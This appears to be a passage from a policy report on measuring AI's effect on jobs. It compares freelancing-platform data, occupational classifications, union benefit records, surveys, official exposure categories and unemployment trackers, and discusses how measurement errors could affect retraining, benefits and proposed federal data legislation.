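Job posts measure demand before anyone is hired. On the platform in Demirci and colleagues' study, as few as 25% of posts led to a hire. If posts fall by 21% but the share that lead to a hire rises from 25% to 30%, the number of contracts falls by only about 5%:

0.79 × (0.30 ÷ 0.25) = 0.95

The share of posts that lead to a hire could also fall, in which case contracts would fall by a larger percentage than posts. A post from a client who is only testing prices counts the same as one that leads to months of work.

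Contract and payment data avoid this problem, but they cover only one platform. If a client finds a freelancer on Upwork and later pays them directly, the platform's data show a loss even though the work continues. Hui and colleagues could not observe such work, but they cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. That evidence dates from 2017, before clients had generative AI as an alternative.

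The amounts are often small, too. Freelancers in the Upwork sample earned an average of about $200 a month on the platform and started a job only once every two or three months. A 5% fall in platform earnings would cost the average freelancer $10 a month. How serious that loss is could depend on whether the freelancer has a salary or other income, which public profiles don't show.

Many freelancers on these platforms live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines or Eastern Europe, so a fall in job posts from American clients may mean a loss of income abroad. American payroll and household surveys would not record that loss.

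Upwork's marketplace also covers only work that people can do remotely, so it leaves out driving, food delivery, cleaning and repairs. The driver who loses work on advertising shoots to generated video would not appear in Upwork's figures, even if the freelancer who made the video did.

### One project, two classifications

Platforms and O*NET divide work differently. Upwork starts from what a client wants to buy, while O*NET starts from what people in an occupation do. Suppose a client posts one job for a promotional video with a script, editing and animated graphics. Upwork might place the whole post under "Video & Animation", but the work belongs to three occupations in O*NET. With invented hours and exposure scores, the project could look like this:

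| Part of the project | Closest O*NET occupation | Share of hours | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the script | Writers and authors | 20% | 0.80 |
| Edit the footage | Film and video editors | 50% | 0.40 |
| Animate the graphics | Special effects artists and animators | 30% | 0.50 |

The project has an exposure score of 0.51 when its parts are weighted by hours. If a researcher instead matches the whole post to film and video editors, the score is 0.40, and the project no longer counts as highly exposed. Researchers can't determine which hours to use from the post alone, because clients describe the result they want and not how long each part will take.

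Neither classification fully describes the freelancer's work. The post leaves out the time they spent bidding for jobs they didn't get, and none of O*NET's three occupations shows that one person did all three parts.

Platform categories also change. The platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied replaced the skill "news writing style" with "news writing", so a simple count would have shown one skill disappearing and another emerging. They avoided this by grouping skills with similar meanings.

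Platform studies still depend partly on O*NET. Hui and colleagues chose writing as the affected field partly because it ranked high in the 2023 exposure scores, and Demirci and colleagues used the Felten index to support their choice of groups. The fall in writing jobs is evidence that those scores identified a vulnerable field. But programming also has high exposure, and demand for some kinds of programming grew, so a high score did not predict whether clients would buy more or less.

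Linking freelancers' platform work to their earlier jobs would help researchers compare the two systems. Seifried (2021) did this for 4,771 Upwork freelancers, comparing the skills in their online work with those in their last offline job. Repeating this comparison with current data could show whether people who lose work in one occupation find projects in another, but only for people who still have an active profile.

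## What can union records and surveys add?

A set builder may work on eight productions in a year, each for a different company. Freelancing platforms will have no record of this work, but a union benefit plan may have records of all eight jobs because, under many American film and television contracts, every employer pays into shared pension and health plans and reports how much each person worked.

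Unions also survey their members, negotiate lists of job classifications, and receive grievances and notices about AI. Each kind of evidence counts something different:

| Evidence | What it counts | What it can show about short jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-plan reports | Hours, days or earnings under union contracts | One person's total work for many employers |
| Member surveys | What people say has happened to them, or what they expect | Commissions that never reached a contract |
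| Contract classifications | The jobs a contract covers | Crafts that official lists merge |
| Grievances and notices | Disputes, and AI uses that employers must report | Which employer or project involved AI |

Researchers have made little use of this material. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 widely cited publications on AI and employment and found that their data came from governments, AI companies and other businesses. It calls for more data from workers.

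### How benefit plans record short jobs

The Motion Picture Industry Pension and Health Plans (MPI) cover many Hollywood crew members, including members of IATSE, the main union for film, television and stage crews. In a guide, MPI (2026) tells employers of casting staff to pay contributions for every hour an assistant works in a week. The accompanying form has spaces for an employer number and a production number. With both numbers, an analyst could follow a worker across companies and tell whether a craft lost hours because there were fewer productions or because each one needed less work.

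Suppose the set builder's eight jobs last 200 hours each, and the next year there are only five such jobs. Total hours fall 38%, from 1,600 to 1,000, and the plan's records would show that loss directly. The Current Population Survey would still count the set builder as employed in any week with at least one hour of paid work, and each company's payroll would show only a short job that had ended.

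But these records were designed to fund benefits, and the hours they list can differ from the hours people work. The Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal* (2024) reports that studios owe an added health contribution for each hour "worked or guaranteed". If a contract guarantees 50 hours and AI cuts the work from 48 hours to 40, contributions on the guaranteed hours stay the same.

Pension credits are even less precise. IATSE Local 728 (2025) told its members that anyone with at least 65 credited hours in 2023 would get credit for a full pension year. The rule was meant to protect people who had lost work that year, but it also means that a count of pension years would hide much of the loss.

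Counts of insured members have a similar problem. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, requires $28,090 in covered earnings or 108 eligible workdays for its 2026 health coverage, according to Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026). The union's president says a substantial majority of members don't qualify. The number of insured members drops by one if an actor with low earnings goes from 110 days to 105, but doesn't change if another goes from 60 days to 20.

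The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and its health fund receives a percentage of their earnings up to a cap. A new contract can change the fund's totals even when writers' work and earnings stay the same. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract, the contribution rate rose from 13% to 16.25%, and the cap on a film project rose from $250,000 to $325,000. The contribution for a $300,000 screenplay therefore goes from $32,500 to $48,750, a 50% increase. In July 2027, the earnings needed for coverage will rise to $53,773, so a writer who earns a steady $50,000 will no longer qualify.

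The original reports of hours or earnings are therefore more useful than totals of contributions, credits or insured people. But MPI does not appear to publish hours by craft or production. Public filings are also slow to come out. Milliman's *Multiemployer health and welfare fund statistics* (2026) analyses the financial disclosures of 1,220 plans with about 4.8 million members, but in February 2026 its latest data were for 2023.

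### What do the writers' records show?

The WGA publishes more about its members' work than most benefit plans do. WGA's *Member Updates* (2025) reports that about 37% fewer television series under the union's contracts aired in the 2023–24 season than the season before, and that the series employed 1,319 fewer writers. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* reports that 1,819 jobs remained.

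These figures make it possible to separate the number of series from the number of writers on each:

change factor for jobs per series = 0.58 ÷ 0.63 = 0.92

Writing jobs per series therefore fell by about 8%, and most of the overall loss came from the drop in the number of series. If studios were using AI to employ fewer writers on each show, the effect would be part of that 8%, along with any other reason for smaller teams.

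Senior writers lost almost as large a share of their jobs as junior ones. Jobs for co-executive producers and above fell by 40%, which implies a fall of about 44% for jobs below that level. In the ADP payroll study, by contrast, employment fell for young workers in exposed jobs, while older workers showed no comparable decline.

The WGA blames cancelled cable subscriptions, fewer streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the 2023 strike. The last explanation suits the union because it puts the blame on the studios. But the union also fought for limits on AI during that strike, so it had little reason to play down AI's role.

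Its figures for film writers show why counts and earnings need to be read together:

| First three quarters of the year | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters working | 1,947 | 1,651 | −15% |
| Total earnings | $356.9 million | $333.9 million | −6% |
| Earnings per working screenwriter | $183,000 | $202,000 | +10% |

The first two rows come from the WGA's employment snapshot, and the third is one divided by the other. Average earnings rose even though 296 fewer people had work, perhaps because lower-paid writers were the most likely to be out of work. Average budgets on freelancing platforms can rise in the same way when low-budget jobs disappear.

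The guild also has self-reported earnings records. WGA's *Dues & Earnings* explains that members declare their gross earnings every quarter and owe dues of $25 plus 1.5% of those earnings, which gives them a small incentive to underreport. According to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline article, 27% fewer members of the guild's western branch reported any earnings in 2025 than at the peak three years earlier. This measure captures members who lost all their work under guild contracts, but not those who went from ten months of work to two.

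### Strikes, relocation and fewer commissions

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Information* (2026) shows that hours worked in film and video fell by 15.8% in 2023, 10.7% in 2024 and 4.1% in 2025. The figures include unincorporated self-employed people as well as employees. By 2025, hours were about 28% below their 2022 level (0.842 × 0.893 × 0.959 = 0.72).

Writers and actors were both on strike for part of 2023, so that year's drop in hours is weak evidence about AI's effect. If strikes were the only cause, hours should have recovered in 2024, but they kept falling, which means something else was reducing the work.

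Relocation is one likely cause. Hollywood's unions commissioned the consultancy EY to study major studios' productions from 1999 to 2024, much of it before generative AI. Fuster (2026) reports in *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* that the share of film production spending going to films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 74% to 42%. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) adds that these films' share of cast and crew fell from 72% to 43%.

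When a shoot moves from Los Angeles to London, the Los Angeles crew's hours disappear from the plan's records just as they would if AI had replaced the shoot. The effect can be especially large in a single city. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports a county analysis that found film production in Los Angeles fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025.

The unions published the EY study while the industry was asking Congress for a tax incentive to keep production in the country, so they had a reason to stress relocation. In contract talks about AI, they have a reason to stress AI instead. Interests also differ between unions. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that some unions want stronger protections, while the building trades already benefit from data centre construction.

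### What happens when unions ask their members

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether they have lost work to AI. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, which represents writers, illustrators and translators in the United Kingdom, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports 787 responses, in which 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI.

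In one survey, far fewer translators reported losing work or income than expected AI to harm them. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* notes that 77% expected harm, about twice the share who said they had lost work, and that 43% said AI had reduced their income.

The question about lost work doesn't measure how much work anyone lost, so a translator who lost one small commission counts the same as one who lost every client. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* also describes the 36% and 26% more narrowly, as "cancelled or redirected commissions" rather than lost work in general.

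The response rate was at most 6.3%, even if every response came from a member. That leaves plenty of room for bias, because people who have lost work to AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. If they are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, and s is the share of respondents who report a loss, then:

true share = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

For the translators' 36%, the result depends heavily on k:

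| Likelihood of responding, compared with translators who have lost no work | True share who lost work |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 53% |
| Equally likely | 36% |
| Twice as likely | 22% |
| Three times as likely | 16% |
| Five times as likely | 10% |

The top row is possible because people who have lost most of their work may leave the profession and let their membership lapse. Nobody knows the value of k, but the union could estimate it by phoning a random sample of members who didn't reply. The Society of Authors used the same results in a June 2025 campaign, so the figures' reappearance that year is not evidence of new losses.

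Random samples avoid some of this bias. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults, whose headline figure for jobs lost to AI was 3%. This is compatible with the translators' 36%, because a freelancer can lose a commission without losing a job, and translation is more exposed than most work. The poll also leaves out anyone who lost a job and was still unemployed, and a sample of 1,250 would contain very few translators.

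The Animation Guild, an IATSE branch, asked its members mostly about their attitudes in its March 2024 survey. Animation Magazine reported that 61% of respondents were "extremely concerned" about AI's effect on their job prospects and that 67% did not feel favourably about its use at work, but neither figure measures lost work.

The survey also had a bargaining purpose. Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm on AI’s potential* reported the results, along with members' demands, between rounds of contract talks. According to the article, all members wanted the contract to prohibit generative AI in the work it covers. Yet a third of survey respondents did not view the technology unfavourably. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the questions had very different wording or samples.

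The Animation Guild's best-known statistic comes from employers. According to its *AI and Animation*, the guild and three other organisations commissioned a survey of 300 executives in late 2023. The consultancy CVL Economics used the survey to forecast that AI would affect enough tasks in 21.4% of American film, television and animation jobs for employers to consolidate, replace or eliminate them by 2026. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact Demands Urgent Attention* (2024) puts this at about 118,500 jobs. The forecast is closer to an exposure score than to a count of losses, and the later fall in film work can't confirm it, because relocation and weak demand would have reduced employment anyway.

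Smaller surveys can help researchers decide what to measure. For *A Workers' Inquiry*, Ahmed (2025) worked with the Canadian Animation Guild to survey animation workers in British Columbia about job losses, consent and the value of their art. The project also aimed to strengthen workers' position, so its results are better used to write questions for a larger survey than to estimate how common job losses are.

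### Roles that contracts name and the SOC merges

Union contracts often distinguish jobs that the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) combines. IATSE Local 871 (2026) represents script supervisors, production coordinators, accountants, script coordinators and writers' room assistants, among others. The SOC has no detailed occupation for any of these film crafts. The matches below are approximate, since coders rely on how each person describes the job:

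| Local 871 craft | Nearest SOC occupation | Distinction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Script supervisor | Secretaries and administrative assistants | Checking continuity on set |
| Production coordinator | Production, planning and expediting clerks | Organising a temporary crew instead of a factory schedule |
| Production accountant | Accountants and auditors | Tracking one production's budget |
| Script coordinator | Secretaries and administrative assistants | Managing and proofreading successive drafts |
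| Writers' room assistant | Secretaries and administrative assistants | Recording ideas as writers develop a story |

Three of the five crafts could end up in the same SOC occupation, although AI may affect them very differently. A chatbot can compare two drafts or summarise a meeting, but a script supervisor has to notice on set that an actor has picked up the glass with the wrong hand. Office staff in other industries vastly outnumber all three crafts, so the occupation's exposure score would mainly reflect the work of those staff.

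Union classifications have their own gaps. They are used to set pay and define which jobs a contract covers, so they don't have to list every task or estimate how long it takes. They also change when a union recruits new groups. Local 871, for example, began to represent script coordinators and writers' room assistants only in the 2010s, so membership counts from before and after would show growth in these crafts even if the number of people doing the work had stayed the same.

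### What AI notices and grievances reveal

Some contracts now require companies to tell the union about certain uses of AI. Under the WGA's 2026 agreement, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

A notice of this kind records a company's decision, so it doesn't depend on a member's memory or fears. But it covers the sale of old scripts as training material, not the use of AI to write new ones. One notice might concern a single film and another a whole library, and neither would show whether anyone had lost work. A studio could also stop commissioning first drafts without licensing anything.

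Grievances come closer to individual harm because someone has to allege that an employer broke the contract. But members may not file one because they don't know that a company used AI, fear losing future work, or have no contract clause to rely on. A writer whom a studio never hires is unlikely to have a grievance. A rise in grievances could mean that AI had become more harmful, or that a new contract had given members more rights to enforce. For example, SAG-AFTRA members ratified an agreement with further AI protections in June 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026).

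### Which records would isolate AI's effect?

None of these sources isolates AI's effect on employment. Surveys include questions about AI but don't measure hours, and benefit plans measure work without recording whether a production used AI.

MPI's form suggests a way to connect the two. Each report already has a place for a production number, so an employer could declare once per production which tasks it did with AI. Researchers could then compare hours by craft on similar productions. Suppose set builders' hours fall by 30% on productions that adopt AI-generated backgrounds and by 10% on productions of the same type, budget and location that don't:

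relative fall in hours = 1 − (0.70 ÷ 0.90) = 0.22

The 22% would be a much better estimate of AI's effect than the full 30%, although tight budgets might lead producers both to adopt AI and to build fewer sets.

This comparison would miss productions that never hire a crew. If an advertiser replaces a whole shoot with generated video, no one reports hours, so the plan has no record of a production to compare. Measuring this loss of derived demand would also require counts of shoots and finished advertisements.

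Researchers would also need to follow people who leave union work. A set builder whose reported hours fall to zero may have retired, moved to a non-union production or started building kitchens. Linking plan records to tax data could distinguish some of these cases. It would reveal little about data annotators and others whose employers have no union contract, because no plan tracks their hours.

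## How do measurement errors distort policy?

Governments use exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, sort unemployment claims and inform career advice. But retraining, unemployment insurance and portable benefits don't currently use these scores to decide who qualifies. Wrong scores therefore do most of their harm indirectly, by changing what officials forecast and monitor, and which training they fund. People missing from the data may also go without benefits, but usually because the law excludes them, not because of a score.

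### How the 2023 scores reached policymakers

Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere's research lab, traced studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the 2023 scores. Their list, which they say is incomplete, includes work by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. It also includes a 2026 report on career pathways that uses the scores only indirectly, by drawing on later studies that had used them. Readers of that report would have to follow its references back to find out that its results rest partly on ratings from the time of GPT-4.

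Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores estimate whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, but policymakers want to know which workers need protection, which regions are at risk and how labour markets will adjust. Lund and colleagues argue that the original paper stated its limits clearly, but that later users don't always repeat them. This is evidence about how researchers cite the scores, and it doesn't show that any government made a worse decision because of them.

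Using the scores abroad can also narrow what a study covers. The Danish study of chatbots and payrolls was limited to occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications. A British study by Serôdio also used a crosswalk, which required assuming that matched occupations were equivalent.

### The official exposure categories

In August 2026 the US government published its own classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five existing measures to help people plan careers. Three estimate what AI could do: the Felten index, the 2023 scores, and a measure by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The Bureau's method has four steps:

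1. Replace each occupation's score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same measure.
2. Estimate missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's major group. This filled 211 of 4,155 values and affected 75 occupations.
3. Take the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two usage ranks.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

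Combining measures reduces the influence of any one rater, but three of these five depend on the same 2023 framework. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied it with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Claude measure relies on the 2023 ratings. If an occupation's theoretical ranks are 0.80 and 0.78 on the two related measures and 0.30 on the Felten index, the median is 0.78, and it would be the same for any Felten rank below 0.78.

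All five sources also share O*NET's gaps. Most leave out image and video generation, and the theoretical ones assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Because the categories are relative, they wouldn't change if every occupation's exposure doubled.

The Bureau itself warns that a category is not a forecast of jobs, wages, adoption or replacement, and that low exposure doesn't mean an occupation is safe. TechInformed reports that web developers and customer service representatives are both among the 206 occupations with very high exposure. Yet the Bureau expects web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and customer service jobs to fall by 5%, or 141,800. A training agency that avoided every occupation in the top category would turn people away from a growing occupation as well as a shrinking one.

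Such differences may arise because automation can remove either the easy or the difficult part of a job. Lund and colleagues describe research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on job postings in 39 countries, which found that automation predicted job loss and stagnant wages only when it lowered the expertise a job requires. Exposure scores don't distinguish between the two kinds of automation.

### From scores to employment projections

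According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff preparing the ten-year projections used exposure scores (the Felten index, and later the 2023 scores) to identify the occupations AI was most likely to affect. They then researched those occupations in detail, considered whether AI would replace labour or increase demand, and adjusted the projections where they found convincing evidence. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) illustrates this approach with case studies from the 2023–33 projections.

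An exposure score that is too low could keep an occupation off the Bureau of Labor Statistics' research list. Set builders are a likely example, but the Bureau has other ways to notice them. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that staff also interview experts, read outside research, and consider image and video generation.

A score that is too high probably does less damage at this stage, since research can correct it before anyone changes a projection. The larger risk may be that AI spreads faster than past technologies, because the Bureau assumes about the same gradual pace and acknowledges that its methods are not designed for extremely rapid structural change.

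Errors in national projections can carry over into state projections. Cunningham (2026) explains in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* that Oregon follows the Bureau's methods and applies its national "change factors", which adjust how many people in an occupation each industry is expected to employ. Oregon projects that customer service jobs will fall from 23,153 in 2024 to 21,828 in 2034. If the national factors overstated the decline by two percentage points, Oregon's figure for 2034 would be about 460 jobs too low. Other states that applied the same factors would repeat the error, so comparing their projections wouldn't reveal it. However, Oregon updates its projections every year, and local employment data would gradually correct them.

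### California's unemployment tracker

California uses AI exposure scores to watch for layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tracker that the state's employment department developed with University of California researchers. People who claim unemployment insurance choose their previous occupation from a list, and the tracker attaches an exposure score to it. One version uses the 2023 beta scores and classes an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.49, which puts it in the top quarter. A second version uses Claude data.

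The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) showed no statewide surge in unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from these occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Hyman and colleagues can't say how much AI contributed, because technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring. The October 2026 update on the tracker reports a modest monthly fall in claims from highly exposed occupations.

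Hyman and colleagues tested whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs by examining six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks, which is good evidence that the tracker can detect a large layoff. It is much less sensitive to scattered losses among people who can't claim. Suppose 150 employees and 50 contractors lose their work. If 58% of the employees file and none of the contractors can, the state receives 87 claims for 200 people who lost work.

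The tracker also can't detect a job that a company never fills, so it would miss most of the gap the ADP study found among young workers. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed occupations, but they note that many young people haven't worked long enough to qualify.

### Which distortions have researchers documented?

Some distortions are documented. California's tracker leaves out most self-employed people, as its designers acknowledge. The official exposure categories still use ratings of AI from 2023. A change in a survey question can also look like a change in the economy. Palagashvili reports that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Reported use rose from 10% to 17%. If a law had released extra training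 money once adoption passed 15%, the new wording alone would have triggered it.

Measurement errors could plausibly harm individual workers. Officials could read steady unemployment claims as proof that nobody needs help, or overlook an occupation because of its low score. A training board could steer people away from a growing field. So far, though, none of the studies of exposure scores identifies a worker who lost a training place or a benefit because of a score.

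### How a targeting rule loses people

The risk would grow if governments used scores to decide who gets help. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 workers lose their work. A rule based on occupation flags 300 people as at risk, including 60 of the 100, so it misses 40. If 25 of the 60 are contractors whom the benefit excludes, only 35 of the 100 receive help:

share helped = share flagged × share of those flagged who qualify = 0.60 × (35 ÷ 60) = 0.35

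The rule is still useful because flagged workers are 3.5 times as likely as the others to lose work. One in five flagged workers loses work, compared with 40 of the 700 others, or about one in 17. A researcher could fairly say that the score predicts job loss, even though 65 of the 100 people who need help don't get it.

How much a better score would help depends on the benefit's eligibility rules. Suppose 15 of the 40 missed workers are also contractors:

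| Change | People helped, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| The rule flags all 100, but contractors remain excluded | 60 |
| The rule stays the same, but contractors qualify | 60 |
| Both changes | 100 |

In this example, perfecting the score achieves no more than changing one sentence of the law.

The rule also flags 240 people who keep their work. They add no cost if the programme pays only after a loss, but they can if it acts in advance. If the 25 excluded contractors are the only flagged people who don't qualify, and the other 275 each take a $2,000 course, the total is $550,000, or about $15,700 for each of the 35 who later lose work. Some of that money may still be well spent, because the training could help other participants keep their jobs.

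### High exposure does not mean high need

Even a perfect exposure score would not show who needs support. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of US workers, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Their index combines savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how easily skills transfer to other work, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

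Exposure and capacity to adapt tend to rise together. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. If the 300 flagged workers in the example had the same mix, about 214 of them would be comparatively well placed to find other work. Manning and Aguirre also identify 6.1 million workers with both high exposure and low capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

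This makes a strong case against sending help to every highly exposed occupation. The index estimates how well people would cope with losing their jobs, but like exposure scores, it is limited by giving everyone in an occupation the same rating. A software developer with no savings and a sick parent could look well prepared because other developers are. A lawyer may still go months without income even if lawyers adapt easily on average.

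### Retraining

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, generally ties training money to occupations that are in demand locally or somewhere the worker is willing to move. State and local boards use employment projections to help identify those occupations. Errors in the projections could affect which courses people can take, even though the law doesn't mention exposure scores.

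Rating errors matter most when a board is choosing courses. A board that avoided occupations with exposure scores above 0.5 would reject court reporting based on its 2023 score but accept it based on its calibrated 2026 score. A missing task could also change the decision, as could mistaking high exposure for falling demand.

The law's eligibility rules are broader than those of unemployment insurance. A self-employed person can count as a "dislocated worker" if they are unemployed because of economic conditions in their community or a natural disaster. A translator who has lost half her clients to AI may not qualify, because she is still working and business in her city is otherwise good. She might qualify under the law's separate programme for adults, which gives priority to people on low incomes, among others.

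California is preparing to use exposure data more directly. Its Employment Development Department is combining exposure measures with state employment data to help people adapt, according to the *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. The state has also put nearly $750,000 into an AI workforce strategy for its 45 local boards. It has not said that it will use exposure categories to decide who gets training.

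Palagashvili argues that US tax law favours machines over people, because a business can immediately deduct the full cost of equipment, while tax relief for training is capped at $5,250 per employee and has many restrictions. Changing these rules might encourage firms to retrain staff, but people without an employer, such as solo freelancers, would still have to find the time and money themselves.

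### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance doesn't use exposure scores, so rating error has no direct effect on who receives it. Its main problem is coverage. In California, people who lose a job through no fault of their own and have earned enough beforehand can receive half their previous weekly pay, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. A worker who earned $1,500 a week would get 30% of that pay. Self-employed people, including gig workers, generally don't qualify. Some immigrants don't qualify because of their legal status, and neither do young people with a short work history.

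With an occupation-based supplement, errors in the exposure ratings would affect who receives benefits. Suppose a state added $100 a week for people from highly exposed occupations, using the tracker's threshold of 0.49. A former employee whose occupation scored 0.48 would get nothing extra, although newer ratings might put it well above the threshold. People would also have a reason to choose a different job title when they filed a claim.

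Extending ordinary unemployment insurance to contractors raises other problems. Employers pay for it through taxes on their employees' wages, and a freelancer with ten clients has no single employer to tax. It is also hard to define when a freelancer is unemployed. Someone with three hours of work this week may have lost most of their clients or may be between projects.

### Portable benefits

Portable benefits stay with a worker who changes clients or employers. Palagashvili reports that by July 2026, ten states had passed laws that let companies contribute to accounts that independent workers own. Under these laws, a contribution doesn't by itself turn a contractor into an employee. The schemes are voluntary, so the laws remove a legal risk for companies but don't guarantee anyone a benefit.

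Exposure scores matter little here, but a state needs a count of contractors to estimate costs. A state with a million workers would plan for 74,000 contractors if it used the July 2023 survey figure of 7.4%, and for 113,000 if it used the 11.3% from 2023 tax records. The larger figure includes people who did contract work alongside an ordinary job, some of whom already have benefits through their employer.

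Even a worker who is counted correctly may get very little. Suppose a freelancer earns $30,000 a year from ten equal clients, and three of them contribute 5% of what they pay to the freelancer's account. The account receives $450 a year, compared with $1,500 if all ten contributed. Neither sum would replace much lost income. People who work for cash are likely to get nothing, since a household that pays a cleaner informally is unlikely to set up an account.

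Palagashvili wants Congress to give companies the same legal protection nationwide, because workers who leave payrolls can lose their benefits without appearing in unemployment figures. The main objection is that cheap, optional benefits could encourage companies to use contractors instead of employees with full legal protection. Whether this objection holds depends on whether these workers would otherwise have been employees or had no benefits at all, and current data can't show which.

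### Better federal data

The most detailed proposal to improve the data is the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced with three colleagues from both parties. It would:

- add questions about AI to five federal surveys, including the Current Population Survey
- set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers and employers to share data on how people use AI
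- require employers that give legal notice of a mass layoff to say whether AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate its share of the job losses
- track how workers move between occupations, for at least 15 occupations
- publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, with ranges of uncertainty, and later score their accuracy
- require state and local boards to consider these forecasts when they update their lists of occupations in demand.

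The Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) lists it as introduced on 3 December 2025 and referred to a Senate committee, with no amendments. Banks and the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper urged support for it at a subcommittee hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

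The scored forecasts may be the Act's most useful feature. Exposure studies rarely make predictions that anyone can later check, whereas the Act would compare each forecast with simple alternatives such as extending past trends. But it would require forecasts by official occupation code, so it would do little for data annotators or anyone else without a code. Its list of topics for new survey questions also omits self-employment and platform work. Palagashvili supports the Act and suggests additions, including a regular count of new businesses that are unlikely to hire staff and secure links between firms' answers about AI and records of hiring and pay.

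The layoff notices would cover less than they might appear to, because a company that stops hiring or drops its freelancers doesn't carry out a mass layoff. Employers would also have to estimate AI's share of the cuts themselves, and the law would accept a good-faith estimate. Some managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may avoid mentioning it.

The Act's individual sums add up to a modest $53.5 million over five years, which Congress would still have to appropriate separately. It provides no extra money for the survey questions or the data on job moves, so the agencies would have to pay for them from existing budgets. If the questions added one minute to the interview for each of the 60,000 households in the Current Population Survey, they would take up 1,000 hours of people's time a month, and longer interviews could make more people refuse to take part.

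Linking records creates a privacy risk, especially in small occupations. Oregon has only 163 radiologists, so a table by age, county and employer could identify one of them even without a name. The Act requires anonymity for data that companies share voluntarily, limits its use to statistics, and bars using it for regulatory enforcement or antitrust action. These protections may persuade more companies to take part, but they also prevent regulators from using the data against an employer that broke the law.

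Better data would also take time. The government would have up to 240 days to choose the occupations and another six months to publish the first forecasts, or about 14 months in all. The first figures on job moves could take 18 months. A study of a possible programme to help workers displaced by AI, modelled partly on past help for workers displaced by trade, would be due within two years.

### Asking workers to help set the measures

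Lund and colleagues recommend treating workers as partners in research, because workers know which tasks are changing and which are missing from official lists. They describe a study by Shao and colleagues, in which 1,500 workers judged 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues found tasks that AI could do but that workers didn't want it to do. Where workers have some say over how they do their jobs, an exposure score may therefore overstate how much employers will automate.

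This remedy addresses missing tasks more directly than a new survey question would. Extending TaskNet's method to every O*NET occupation would require roughly 69,000 people. Paying them an assumed $20 each would cost about $1.4 million, less than 3% of the PREPARE Act's total, but finding willing people in rare occupations could cost much more than paying them.

The harder problem is choosing who should represent an occupation. Freelancers are harder to find than employees, and people who have already left the field because of AI are harder still. If money depends on the answers, participants also have a reason to exaggerate how vulnerable their work is. Researchers could reduce this risk by having different people describe the tasks and rate their exposure, and by publishing the task lists before anyone decides how to use them.

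### Paying people when their income falls

Another approach is to pay people when they lose work instead of trying to predict who will. Lund and colleagues favour policies with clear triggers over those tied to one forecast. A trigger based on a national statistic would still have that statistic's faults, as the change in the Census Bureau's question shows. One based on a person's own income would not need an occupation code, a task list or proof that AI was responsible.

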